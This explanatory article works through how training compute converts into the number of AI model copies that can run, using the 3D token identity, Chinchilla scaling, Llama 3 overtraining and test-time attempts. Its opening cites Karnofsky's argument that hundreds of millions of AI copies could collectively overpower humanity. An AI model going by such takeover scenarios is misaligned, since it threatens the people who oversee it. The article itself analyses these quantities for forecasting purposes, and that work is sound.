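# How overtraining, distillation, quantization and mixture-of-experts change the number of AI copies a training run can support

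## How a training budget converts into running copies

Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running a copy of it, so the computers that trained the model can afterwards run many copies at the same time. The number of copies depends on how much computing went into training and how much each copy needs, and both vary with how developers build the model. People who study the effects of advanced AI use this number to estimate how much work such systems could do in total.

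In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems would not need superhuman intelligence to overpower humanity, because numbers might be enough. He considered a system that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Karnofsky estimated that its owner could use the computing power that went into creating it to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each" without buying more chips. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

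Karnofsky divides the compute used to train a system by the compute needed to run one copy, and gives his inputs in a footnote. He assumes 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations on a chip) for training and 10^14 FLOP per second for running. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute a human-level system would need by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky adjusted them for a system that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. His figure for running is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is about ten times the compute Cotra expects to be available in 2036. He warns that Cotra meant her report as a bounding exercise, and that he reads it as a forecast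 of one system from one huge training run only to keep the example concrete.

For models that already exist, the calculation can start from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, rather than from the brain. Developers have often published both numbers, and little else is needed.

### The cost of a token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers it has learned in training. To process a token, the chips multiply the parameters with other numbers that stand for the text and add up the results. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains in an appendix. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token. (Some designs use only part of their parameters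 for any given token; N then means the active ones.)

Training takes more compute per token. The chips first make the same pass over each token of the training text, called the forward pass. They then make a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the model predicts the text better. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because the chips must compute corrections both for the parameters and for the inputs to each layer, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains. The two passes together take 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for a training text of D tokens.

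Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used this shortcut to compare models of many sizes in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Researchers still rely on it, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) calls the 2-and-4 split the usual convention. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted each kind of operation separately for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were all within about 10% of 6ND.

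Now divide the cost of training by the cost of one token in use:

6ND / 2N = 3D

The compute used to train a model is enough to run it on three tokens for every token of training text, whatever the model's size, because a bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. The essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* derives the same result for a developer that switches its training cluster over to running the model. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) puts GPT-3's training at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and running it at 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the training compute could run it on 10^12 tokens. This is close to three times the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on, which is 0.9 × 10^12.

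### What the identity assumes

Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input at once. In decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Every copy keeps a KV cache, a working memory of the text it has read and written, so that the chips don't have to process earlier tokens again. This cache grows with the text. Each token takes about 2N FLOP in either stage, so 3D is strictly the total number of tokens read and written. A copy that reads long documents and gives short answers will use most of its share on reading.

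The identity also assumes that chips work equally well at both jobs. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. Training and prefill process many tokens together, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decoding, the chips must fetch the parameters from memory for each new token, and they spend much of their time waiting unless they serve many copies in the same step. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, mentions that memory bandwidth may constrain inference more than training. If a developer got 40% of peak speed in training and 10% in decoding, the same chips over the same hours would yield only a quarter of the 3D tokens. Measured throughput from a working service, such as the figures DeepSeek has published for its V3 model, is a better guide than any formula.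 Lower precision can raise inference output, because chips calculate faster with numbers of fewer bits, and a model that trains in 16 bits may well run in 8.

The 2N count also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention in a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 adds about 2% to the compute per token, averaged over a text of 2,000 tokens. It adds 9% at 10,000 tokens and nearly doubles the compute at 100,000. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that for a given length of text this correction shrinks as models grow. Training also uses compute for attention, so the identity is inaccurate mainly when copies work on much longer texts than the ones they trained on.

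*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes runs that save memory by discarding intermediate results and repeating the forward pass to recover them. Training then takes the equivalent of four forward passes per token instead of three, so the budget converts into 4D tokens instead of 3D, although the model learns nothing extra. The 6ND estimate also covers only training on existing text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and learns from their scores, takes additional compute, and it matters a good deal for reasoning models such as GPT-5.

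### Chinchilla as the baseline

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND count, training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough compute to run the model for 4.2 trillion tokens. A copy that continuously produces 10 tokens a second (about 450 words a minute) produces about 316 million tokens in a year. The budget fixes only the total number of tokens, so it supports about 13,300 copies for a year or 160,000 for a month.

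That is far from several hundred million. Before comparing the two, it helps to know why Chinchilla has the proportions it does, because developers use them as the standard for calling a model overtrained or undertrained.

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to split a fixed training budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They found that in the compute-optimal split, the one with the lowest loss for the budget, model size and text grow together, with about 20 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and about 205 billion for one of 10 billion. This gives the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found further evidence that 20 is close to optimal, using a different collection of text.

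Earlier models were trained on far too little text for their size. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla, trained on about the same budget, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The team also fitted a formula to its results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Gopher had more parameters than it needed and too little training text, so its parameter penalty is only 0.05 while its data penalty is 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94.

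Because the two penalties add up, a developer can trade one against the other. A smaller model can match a larger one by training on more text, but only up to a point. If a model is so small that A/N^a alone exceeds Chinchilla's two penalties combined, no amount of text will let it match Chinchilla. With the fitted values, this happens below about 3 billion parameters.

I would not lean on that number too heavily, and neither should anyone treat 20 as exact.

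For Gopher's training budget, the paper's fitted formula gives an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, while its method based on training curves gives 67 billion. The rule also minimises loss only for a given training budget, without accounting for the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

### Why Karnofsky's figure is so much larger

At 10 tokens a second, Karnofsky's 10^16 seconds of running time come to 10^17 tokens. The identity then requires a D of about 3 × 10^16 training tokens, some 24,000 times Chinchilla's. His running cost of 10^14 FLOP per second implies a model of 5 trillion parameters at that speed, and so nearly 7,000 training tokens per parameter instead of 20. (He fixed the cost per second and not per token, so a different speed would change these numbers.)

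Most of the factor of 24,000 comes from the size of the training run. Under the 20-token rule, parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of the budget. Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP is 1.7 million times Chinchilla's budget, which raises D by a factor of 1,300. A compute-optimal model on that budget would have about 90 trillion parameters, and the budget would support about 17 million copies of it for a year. The remaining factor of 18 comes from Karnofsky pairing the same budget with a model that takes much less compute to run.

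He can do so because his method does not tie training to a quantity of text. It takes the compute needed to run the system from estimates of the brain's computation, and separately estimates how much training such a system would need. The amount of training depends partly on the "horizon", roughly how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* expresses this as a factor H, the number of tokens' worth of processing that goes into one training example. Training then takes H times as much compute, while running each copy takes the same amount as before, so the number of copies rises by a factor of H. The 3 × 10^16 is thus an amount of training compute in units of tokens, and Karnofsky's estimate does not require anyone to find that much text. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much compute he assumes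 training takes.

### Copies per training run and copies per unit of compute

Oddly, the number of copies a training budget can run goes up when training takes more compute. A developer who ruined a training run halfway through and started again would have spent more compute on the model, and that larger amount could run more copies, but the increase would not be progress.

Copies per training run, the figure discussed so far, is how many copies the compute of one training run could support for a stated time. A second figure, copies per unit of compute, is how many copies a fixed stock of chips can run, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. At 10 tokens a second, a copy needs 20N FLOP per second, so copies per unit of compute depends on N but not on D.

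The table applies to the system Karnofsky assumed and to models that follow the training-curve projections of Hoffmann and colleagues. The largest models are far larger than any that team tested.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Copies for a year per training run | Copies on chips delivering 10^18 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1,950 | 5,000,000 |
| 67 billion parameters | 5.8 × 10^23 | 14,000 | 750,000 |
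| 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | 2,100,000 | 5,000 |
| Karnofsky's system | 10^30 | 320,000,000 | 10,000 |

As models grow from 10 billion to 10 trillion parameters, the number of copies per training run rises about a thousandfold, while the number of copies per unit of compute falls a thousandfold. Karnofsky's system has 24,000 times as many copies per training run as Chinchilla, but chips that could run 71 copies of Chinchilla would run only about one copy of his system.

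These models would differ greatly in ability, and fewer but better copies may get more done. Epoch AI, in an analysis of training once and deploying many times, gives the example of a developer who can double output either by running twice as many copies or by using the extra compute to train a more efficient model. Running more copies per unit of compute is therefore an efficiency gain only when the models compared are equally capable. Gopher and Chinchilla are close enough in ability to illustrate such a gain. Chips that run one copy of Gopher can run four of Chinchilla, which is also the better model. Copies per training run rose from about 2,900 to 13,300, slightly more than fourfold because Chinchilla's run used about a sixth more compute by the 6ND count.

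Overtraining, distillation, quantization and mixture-of-experts designs change different terms in this calculation. Overtraining means training a smaller model (lower N) on more text (higher D) than the 20-token rule prescribes. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that it can cut inference compute about fivefold at equal capability, using about sixteen times the training compute. That would multiply copies per training run by 80, with a factor of five from the lower inference compute and a factor of sixteen from the larger training run.

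Distillation also lowers N, by training a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. The number of copies per training run then depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. Quantization leaves N and D unchanged but reduces the hardware resources each operation needs, by storing the model's numbers or computing with them in fewer bits. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many blocks of parameters for each token, which lowers the active N in both training and use. The 3D identity still applies, but the chips must keep every parameter in memory, including those a given token doesn't use.

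## Llama 3 8B: a small model trained far past the compute-optimal point

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is about 75 times the compute-optimal amount for a model of that size, which Meta (2024) put at about 200 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

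Training Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND count, about a fifth more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23. The same compute would run the model for 45 trillion tokens. At 10 tokens a second, that is enough to run 143,000 copies for a year, about 11 times Chinchilla's 13,300. Most of the difference comes from model size, because Chinchilla uses almost nine times as much compute per token, and the rest comes from Meta's slightly larger training run.

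Llama 3 8B and Chinchilla do about equally well on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Chinchilla scored 67.6%, and Microsoft's catalogue page, *Meta Llama 3 8B*, lists 66.6% for Llama. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports 69.4%, but that is for version 3.1 after fine-tuning, a further round of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Chinchilla was tested without fine-tuning, so 66.6% is the fairer comparison.

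### The same number of copies from a run 50 times larger

Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3 on nearly the same amount of text. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, came out in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 53 times as much as the 8B model's. But each copy of the 405B model also takes 50 times as much compute to run, so its training budget would run only 148,000 copies for a year, 4% more than the number of 8B copies that the 8B model's budget would run.

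| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Copies for a year per training run | Copies on chips delivering 10^18 FLOP per second | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70B) | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 710,000 | 67.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 143,000 | 6,250,000 | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 143,000 | 710,000 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 148,000 | 120,000 | 87.3% |

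(The Llama scores here are for the fine-tuned 3.1 versions, to keep the three sizes comparable with each other.)

Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of parameters as Chinchilla, on 11 times as much text. This multiplied the number of copies the training run can support by 11. The extra compute also made the model much better, but it didn't change how many copies each unit of compute can run.

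The 405B model is close to compute-optimal. Meta's researchers trained small models on budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, found the best size for each budget, and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They estimated that the best model for that budget would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. This is about twice Chinchilla's ratio, so the compute-optimal point evidently varies with the text and the training method.

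### What the loss formula predicts

Two models with the same score on one exam may differ in other ways. The loss formula from the Chinchilla study gives a second comparison, but the result depends on which version of its coefficients one uses.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the formula and got different coefficients. They also found more exact values for the original coefficients in comments in the 2022 paper's source files. The table applies both sets to Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B.

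| Coefficients | Model | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Original, unrounded | Llama 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.072 | 1.944 |
| Replication | Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Replication | Llama 3 8B | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 |

Losses from different fits are not comparable, because each fit has its own estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The two models' losses differ by only 0.02 in the original fit and by 0.05 in the replication.

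Shrinking the model from 70 to 8 billion parameters adds about 0.09 to the loss in both fits. Increasing the training text from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens offsets 0.07 of this in the original fit but only 0.04 in the replication, because limited training text accounts for less of Chinchilla's loss in the replication.

The gap of 0.05 can also be expressed as a difference in model size. By the original coefficients, Llama 3 8B has the same predicted loss as a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. By the replicated ones, the equivalent model has about 33 billion parameters, less than half of Chinchilla's size. The replication also raises the minimum size at which a model could match Chinchilla with unlimited text, from the 3 billion parameters given earlier to about 11 billion. By that estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on text like Chinchilla's,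 with the same methods, would never match Chinchilla's loss, however long a developer trained it.

The replication deserves more trust. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed the results of about 240 training runs from a chart in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the colour. They found two faults in the published fit. First, the DeepMind team rounded the exponent on training tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. Second, and more importantly, the team averaged its measure of error over the training runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best values, as the team later confirmed.

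This also resolves an inconsistency in the original study. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the team trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with its two other methods. The replicated formula also gives about 20, though it is uncertain because the losses were read from the colours in a chart, which show each loss only to within about 0.01. Both fits use runs of at most about 500 billion tokens, so applying them to 15 trillion is a long extrapolation.

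### How much is due to better data and methods

According to the replicated formula, Llama 3 8B should be clearly weaker than Chinchilla, but its MMLU score is not clearly lower, probably because its training text and training methods were better.

Llama 3 8B scores about the same as Chinchilla with about one-ninth of the compute per token. The two formulas give rough estimates of how much of this saving comes from overtraining. By the replicated formula, overtraining alone would let Llama 3 8B match a model of 33 billion parameters, a factor of about four. Data and methods would account for the remaining factor of two, from 33 to 70 billion parameters. By the original formula, overtraining accounts for a factor of more than six, and data and methods for only about 1.4.

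The Llama 2 models, from the previous generation, allow a similar estimate. Meta trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B on the same 2 trillion tokens, and Microsoft reports that they scored 45.7% and 69.7% on MMLU. If scores rise linearly as loss falls between those two models, the replicated formula predicts about 56% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens of the same kind of text. Llama 3 8B scored 66.6%, so about half of its gain over Llama 2 7B would be due to better data and methods. The original coefficients predict 61%, which would reduce that share to about a quarter. The linear relationship is a simplifying assumption, and a different curve would change these shares.

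Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, raise the same question about the successive generations of Llama. Based on their own experiments, described below, they warn that the standard formula probably overstates the benefit of the extra text. If they are right, the share due to data and methods is larger than these estimates.

Meta changed the training data a lot between Llama 2 and Llama 3 but hardly changed the model's basic design. It removed duplicate web pages, documents and lines, and included four times as much code. It also used Llama 2 to rate the quality of sample documents, then trained small, fast classifiers on those ratings to filter the whole collection. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the gains mainly to better and more varied data and to the larger scale of training, without separating their effects.

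In one experiment, Meta added practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks to the data used near the end of training. The 8B model's scores on held-out questions rose by 24% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, while the 405B model's scores barely improved. Meta left such practice questions out of this stage when training the released models. A small amount of well-chosen text can evidently raise a small model's score substantially, which is a reason for caution when using one benchmark to judge whether two models are equally capable.

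Meta also changed how it divides text into tokens. A Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, up from 3.17 in Llama 2. At the same number of tokens per second, a copy of Llama 3 therefore writes about a quarter more English text than a copy of Llama 2, and counts based on tokens don't reflect this difference.

### The price of a smaller model

In the trade-off from Villalobos and Atkinson mentioned earlier, using 16 times the training compute (1.2 orders of magnitude) cuts inference compute fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude). Copies per training run increase 80-fold, but only the factor of 5 is a gain in efficiency, since the remaining factor of 16 comes from the larger training run.

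Their figures are for the far end of a range. As a model shrinks, each further saving in inference requires more extra training than the last. They end the range where a small further saving in inference requires an increase in training six times as large. Under the formula, this range is the same for large and small models.

Villalobos and Atkinson used the original coefficients. Recalculating with those coefficients shows that cutting inference compute fivefold takes only five to six times the training compute, not the 16 times they report. With the replicated coefficients, it takes about 14 times, which is close to their figure. A model as good as Chinchilla would then have about 15 billion parameters and need more than 90 trillion training tokens. Their post also gives an example in which 100 times the training compute cuts inference compute tenfold. The replicated formula rules this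 out, since a tenth of Chinchilla's size is 7 billion parameters, well below the minimum of 11 billion.

Llama 3 8B lies inside the range. It took 5.5 times as much compute to train as the 33-billion-parameter model that is its equal under the replicated formula, and it needs about a quarter as much compute to run. Its training run can therefore support about 23 times as many copies.

### Choosing a size for the expected use

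Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much work the model will do. Sardana and colleagues turn the question into a calculation. Suppose a developer wants a certain loss and expects to run the model on T tokens over its lifetime. Training takes 6ND FLOP and running takes 2NT, so the developer should minimise

6ND + 2NT

while holding the loss fixed.

Imagine making the model 1% smaller. The cost of every token, in training and in use, falls by 1%. But the parameter penalty, P = A/N^a, goes up, and the developer has to add training text until the data penalty, Q = B/D^b, has come down by the same amount. That takes an increase of aP/bQ percent in D, which raises only the training part of the bill. The best size is the one where the saving and the extra cost are equal:

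aP / bQ = 1 + T / 3D

The last term, T/3D, is the compute used to run the model over its lifetime divided by the compute used to train it. If nobody will use the model, this term is zero and the equation gives the ordinary compute-optimal split. The more the model will run, the smaller the developer should make it, accepting a larger parameter penalty. No general formula gives N directly, so Sardana and colleagues solve the equation numerically.

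Training a smaller model on more text saves only a modest amount of compute if the model won't be used heavily. For a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens, "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" recommends training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which cuts total compute by 28%. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and only 100 billion tokens of use, the best model still has 6 billion parameters. These results use the original Chinchilla coefficients, so they probably overstate the advantage of small models somewhat.

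The same equation can be solved for the amount of use that would justify Llama 3 8B's ratio of training tokens to parameters. The original coefficients give about 87 trillion tokens, and the replicated ones about 190 trillion. At 10 tokens a second per copy, this is a year's output from roughly 270,000 to 600,000 copies, two to four times as many as the model's training compute could support. Total use on that scale is at least conceivable, because Meta gives its models away for others to run.

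Counting FLOP understates the advantage of small models, because chips do less useful work per second when generating text than when training. Sardana and colleagues redo the calculation in dollars, assuming that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% when generating text. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the alternative that needs the least, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one. The 1% figure is near the worst case, and a busy service that handles many requests together would get closer to peak speed.

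Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, argue that it is impractical for developers to estimate lifetime use before training, as the method requires. They say developers often choose a model size that fits the memory of the device it will run on, then train for as long as they can. Lifetime use also depends on whether a developer wants many attempts at each task that each use little compute, or one answer that uses a lot. Overtraining also has drawbacks that loss does not measure, since a heavily trained small model can be harder to fine-tune and can lose more quality when its weights are stored in fewer bits.

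### Training at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

The formula comes mostly from models trained on fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so its predictions for Llama 3 8B might be wrong. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. They trained the smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. They trained the next smallest, with 370 million parameters, on up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and most of the larger ones on up to 250 or 500.

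Loss kept falling in every case, as did the error rate on tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and simple mathematics. An earlier essay by Harm de Vries had proposed a critical size, about 30% of the compute-optimal one, below which a model could never match the compute-optimal model's quality. Sardana and colleagues found no sign of it. Their results don't quite settle the matter, though, because the loss formula predicts that loss keeps falling forever but never drops below a minimum set by the model's size. Loss that is still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter may already be very close to that minimum.

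They then fitted the formula to their own results several times, starting with the runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter and adding longer ones each time. The predicted curves became flatter with each fit. With only the shorter runs, the estimate of E, the loss that no model can remove, was 0.17, which implies that enough parameters and text would remove nearly all loss. With all the runs, it was 1.45. A developer who extrapolates from ordinary training runs will therefore overestimate the benefit of extreme amounts of text. None of the fits described the 150-million-parameter model's longest runs well, so the formula may have the wrong shape for this range.

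The replication also found that the benefit of more text fades sooner than the original fit implied. Meta's results are somewhat more encouraging. The company reports that its 8B and 70B models improved "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning each doubling of the text improved them by roughly the same amount. It also acknowledges that a larger model could reach the same performance with less training compute, but says developers usually prefer the smaller one because it is much more efficient to run.

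### Shape and working memory

The number of parameters determines how much arithmetic a model does per token, but models of the same size can still differ in speed. A chip can do many of the calculations within a layer of the model at once, but it has to go through the layers in order, because each layer takes the output of the one before as its input. Bian and colleagues measured open models on a single Nvidia A100 chip and found that latency, the time a user waits for a response, differed by up to 3.5 times between models of the same size. Latency rose in proportion to the number of layers. MiniCPM-1B, with about a billion parameters, was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, which is more than ten times larger.

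"Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models" reports training 63 small models of different shapes to measure how much quality a wide, shallow model loses. It adds a factor to the loss formula that depends on the ratio of a model's width to its number of layers. The revised formula helped in choosing the design of Morph-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that is 1.8 times faster than similar open models and about as accurate on a set of standard tests.

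All these measurements are for a chip that serves one request at a time. When a chip serves many copies together, a model's shape matters less for the number of copies, because the chip can work on other copies' tokens while one copy's token waits for its next layer. Shape matters more when copies have to be fast. A copy writing 10 tokens a second can spend a tenth of a second on each, which leaves time for many layers. At 200 tokens a second, it has only 5 milliseconds per token, and a shallow model may be the only kind fast enough. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Chinchilla has 80, so Llama's copies can be faster as well as use less compute.

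The number of copies a chip can run also depends on the memory each copy needs for its KV cache, which holds keys and values for every token in the text. Chinchilla stores 64 sets of keys and values per token in each layer. Llama 3 8B stores only eight, because it uses grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one set. It also has fewer layers, so its cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token at 16 bits per number, compared with 2.6 for Chinchilla. For a text of 8,000 tokens, that comes to about one gigabyte per copy of Llama 3 8B and 21 per copy of Chinchilla. On chips with 80 gigabytes, memory can therefore limit the number of copies long before computing power does. Most of the saving comes from grouped-query attention, a design change that neither the loss formula nor the 3D identity includes.

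### The supply of text

Overtraining needs a lot of text. Sardana and colleagues explicitly assume a developer with plenty of data and limited compute. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter commentary on the release, concludes that developers should train on all the data they have to avoid falling behind competitors.

Many developers have trained small models far past the compute-optimal point. In 2024 Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, about 900 per parameter. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on about 11 trillion tokens, more than 3,500 per parameter. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models that year, or about 60,000 per parameter for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. By the 3D identity, a run on 36 trillion tokens supports about 340,000 copies for a year, regardless of model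 size.

Large models cannot be trained nearly as far past the compute-optimal point. Meta would have needed about 760 trillion tokens to give Llama 3.1 405B as many tokens per parameter as the 8B model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans (range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Even compute-optimal training would eventually reach this limit. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. They also expected larger datasets to help only if the quality stayed high, so the supply of text worth using may be smaller than the total.

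The supply of text directly limits how many copies a training run can support. One pass over 300 trillion tokens would support about 2.9 million copies for a year, about a hundredth of Karnofsky's 300 million. Developers can go beyond this by repeating text, generating it with other models, or spending compute on reinforcement learning, which needs no existing text. However, a model learns less from each repetition of a passage.

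## The train-to-test experiment: model size when each task takes many attempts

The calculations for Llama 3 8B assume that a model answers each request once. A developer can also let a model attempt a task many times and keep an answer that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. With the same amount of compute, a small model can make more attempts than a large one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found that the best model under these conditions is much smaller than the 20-token rule gives and is trained on far more text.

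They measure success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a large model solves a problem 30% of the time, and a model a tenth of its size solves it 5% of the time. The small model can make ten attempts for the compute of one attempt by the large model, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, compared with the large model's 30%. If the small model's chance per attempt were only 3%, ten attempts would give 26%, and the large model would be the better choice.

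### Two budgets

Roberts and colleagues choose the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together, under two limits:

6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ inference budget

The inference budget is the total compute needed to generate one token in each of the k attempts. A smaller model can train on more tokens within the training budget and make more attempts within the inference budget. The main forecast uses an inference budget of 140 billion FLOP, which is the compute Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, needs to generate one token. With that budget, a 7-billion-parameter model can make 10 attempts and a 1-billion-parameter model can make 70.

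Sardana and colleagues minimised the total compute for training and lifetime use. In the train-to-test experiment the two budgets are separate, so compute saved in use cannot be used for a longer training run. All the models in a comparison therefore take the same compute to train.

### Two ways to predict success

The first approach adds a term to the Chinchilla loss formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

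L is now the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over the questions in a task, and G/k^g is the penalty for having only k attempts. With a single attempt this penalty is constant, so the formula reduces to the original one.

Imagine again making the model 1% smaller, with both budgets fully used. The parameter penalty P rises by a percent. The data penalty Q falls by b percent, because the model can train on more text, and the attempts penalty R falls by g percent. At the best size these changes cancel out:

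aP = bQ + gR

Without the last term, the formula gives the ordinary compute-optimal split. The last term increases the penalty on parameters, so the best model has fewer of them. Oddly, the formula implies that a larger inference budget weakens the case for a small model, because R shrinks as the number of attempts grows. In practice, the recommendations hardly changed across the inference budgets that Roberts and colleagues tried.

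The second approach predicts pass@k directly. It can't simply put a model's average success rate into the formula for pass@k, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model has a 10% chance on every question, ten attempts solve 65% of them. If the average is 10% but most questions are nearly hopeless and a few nearly certain, extra attempts help much less. Roberts and colleagues describe this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, s and t. The expected result is then

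pass@k = 1 − β(s, t + k) / β(s, t)

where β is the Beta function from standard mathematics. With s = 0.1 and t = 0.9, the average chance is still 10%, but ten attempts solve only 26% of the questions. The values of s and t for a given model come from the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for its size and training text.

### What the small models achieved

Roberts and colleagues fitted both approaches to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on between 50 million and 120 billion tokens. Porian and colleagues had trained 85 of them for a 2024 study of compute-optimal training. The other 21 are new and were trained with the same settings but on far more tokens per parameter.

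The models were tested on eight tasks. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, while ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA contain science questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other four sets, each with 1,000 short questions on simple facts (such as the capital of Egypt), arithmetic, everyday causes or the positions of objects.

The experiment calculated pass@k from the probability that each model assigns to the exact text of the correct answer, so no model made repeated attempts. Some scores are close to zero on questions that normally come with four options because the model has to produce the wording of the answer instead of choosing it from a list.

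The table compares models trained on 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, with 2 billion FLOP per token for inference. Each model's size determines its number of attempts.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Attempts | pass@k | Best model by ordinary Chinchilla scaling | Attempts | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37M | 27 | 49.9% | 455M | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Arithmetic | 37M | 27 | 57.9% | 901M | 1.1 | 18.4% |
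| Simple facts | 84M | 12 | 14.6% | 901M | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| Everyday causes | 37M | 27 | 8.1% | 901M | 1.1 | 1.4% |
| Positions of objects | 37M | 27 | 6.0% | 901M | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 37M | 27 | 1.4% | 901M | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| SciQ | 37M | 27 | 1.2% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.22% |
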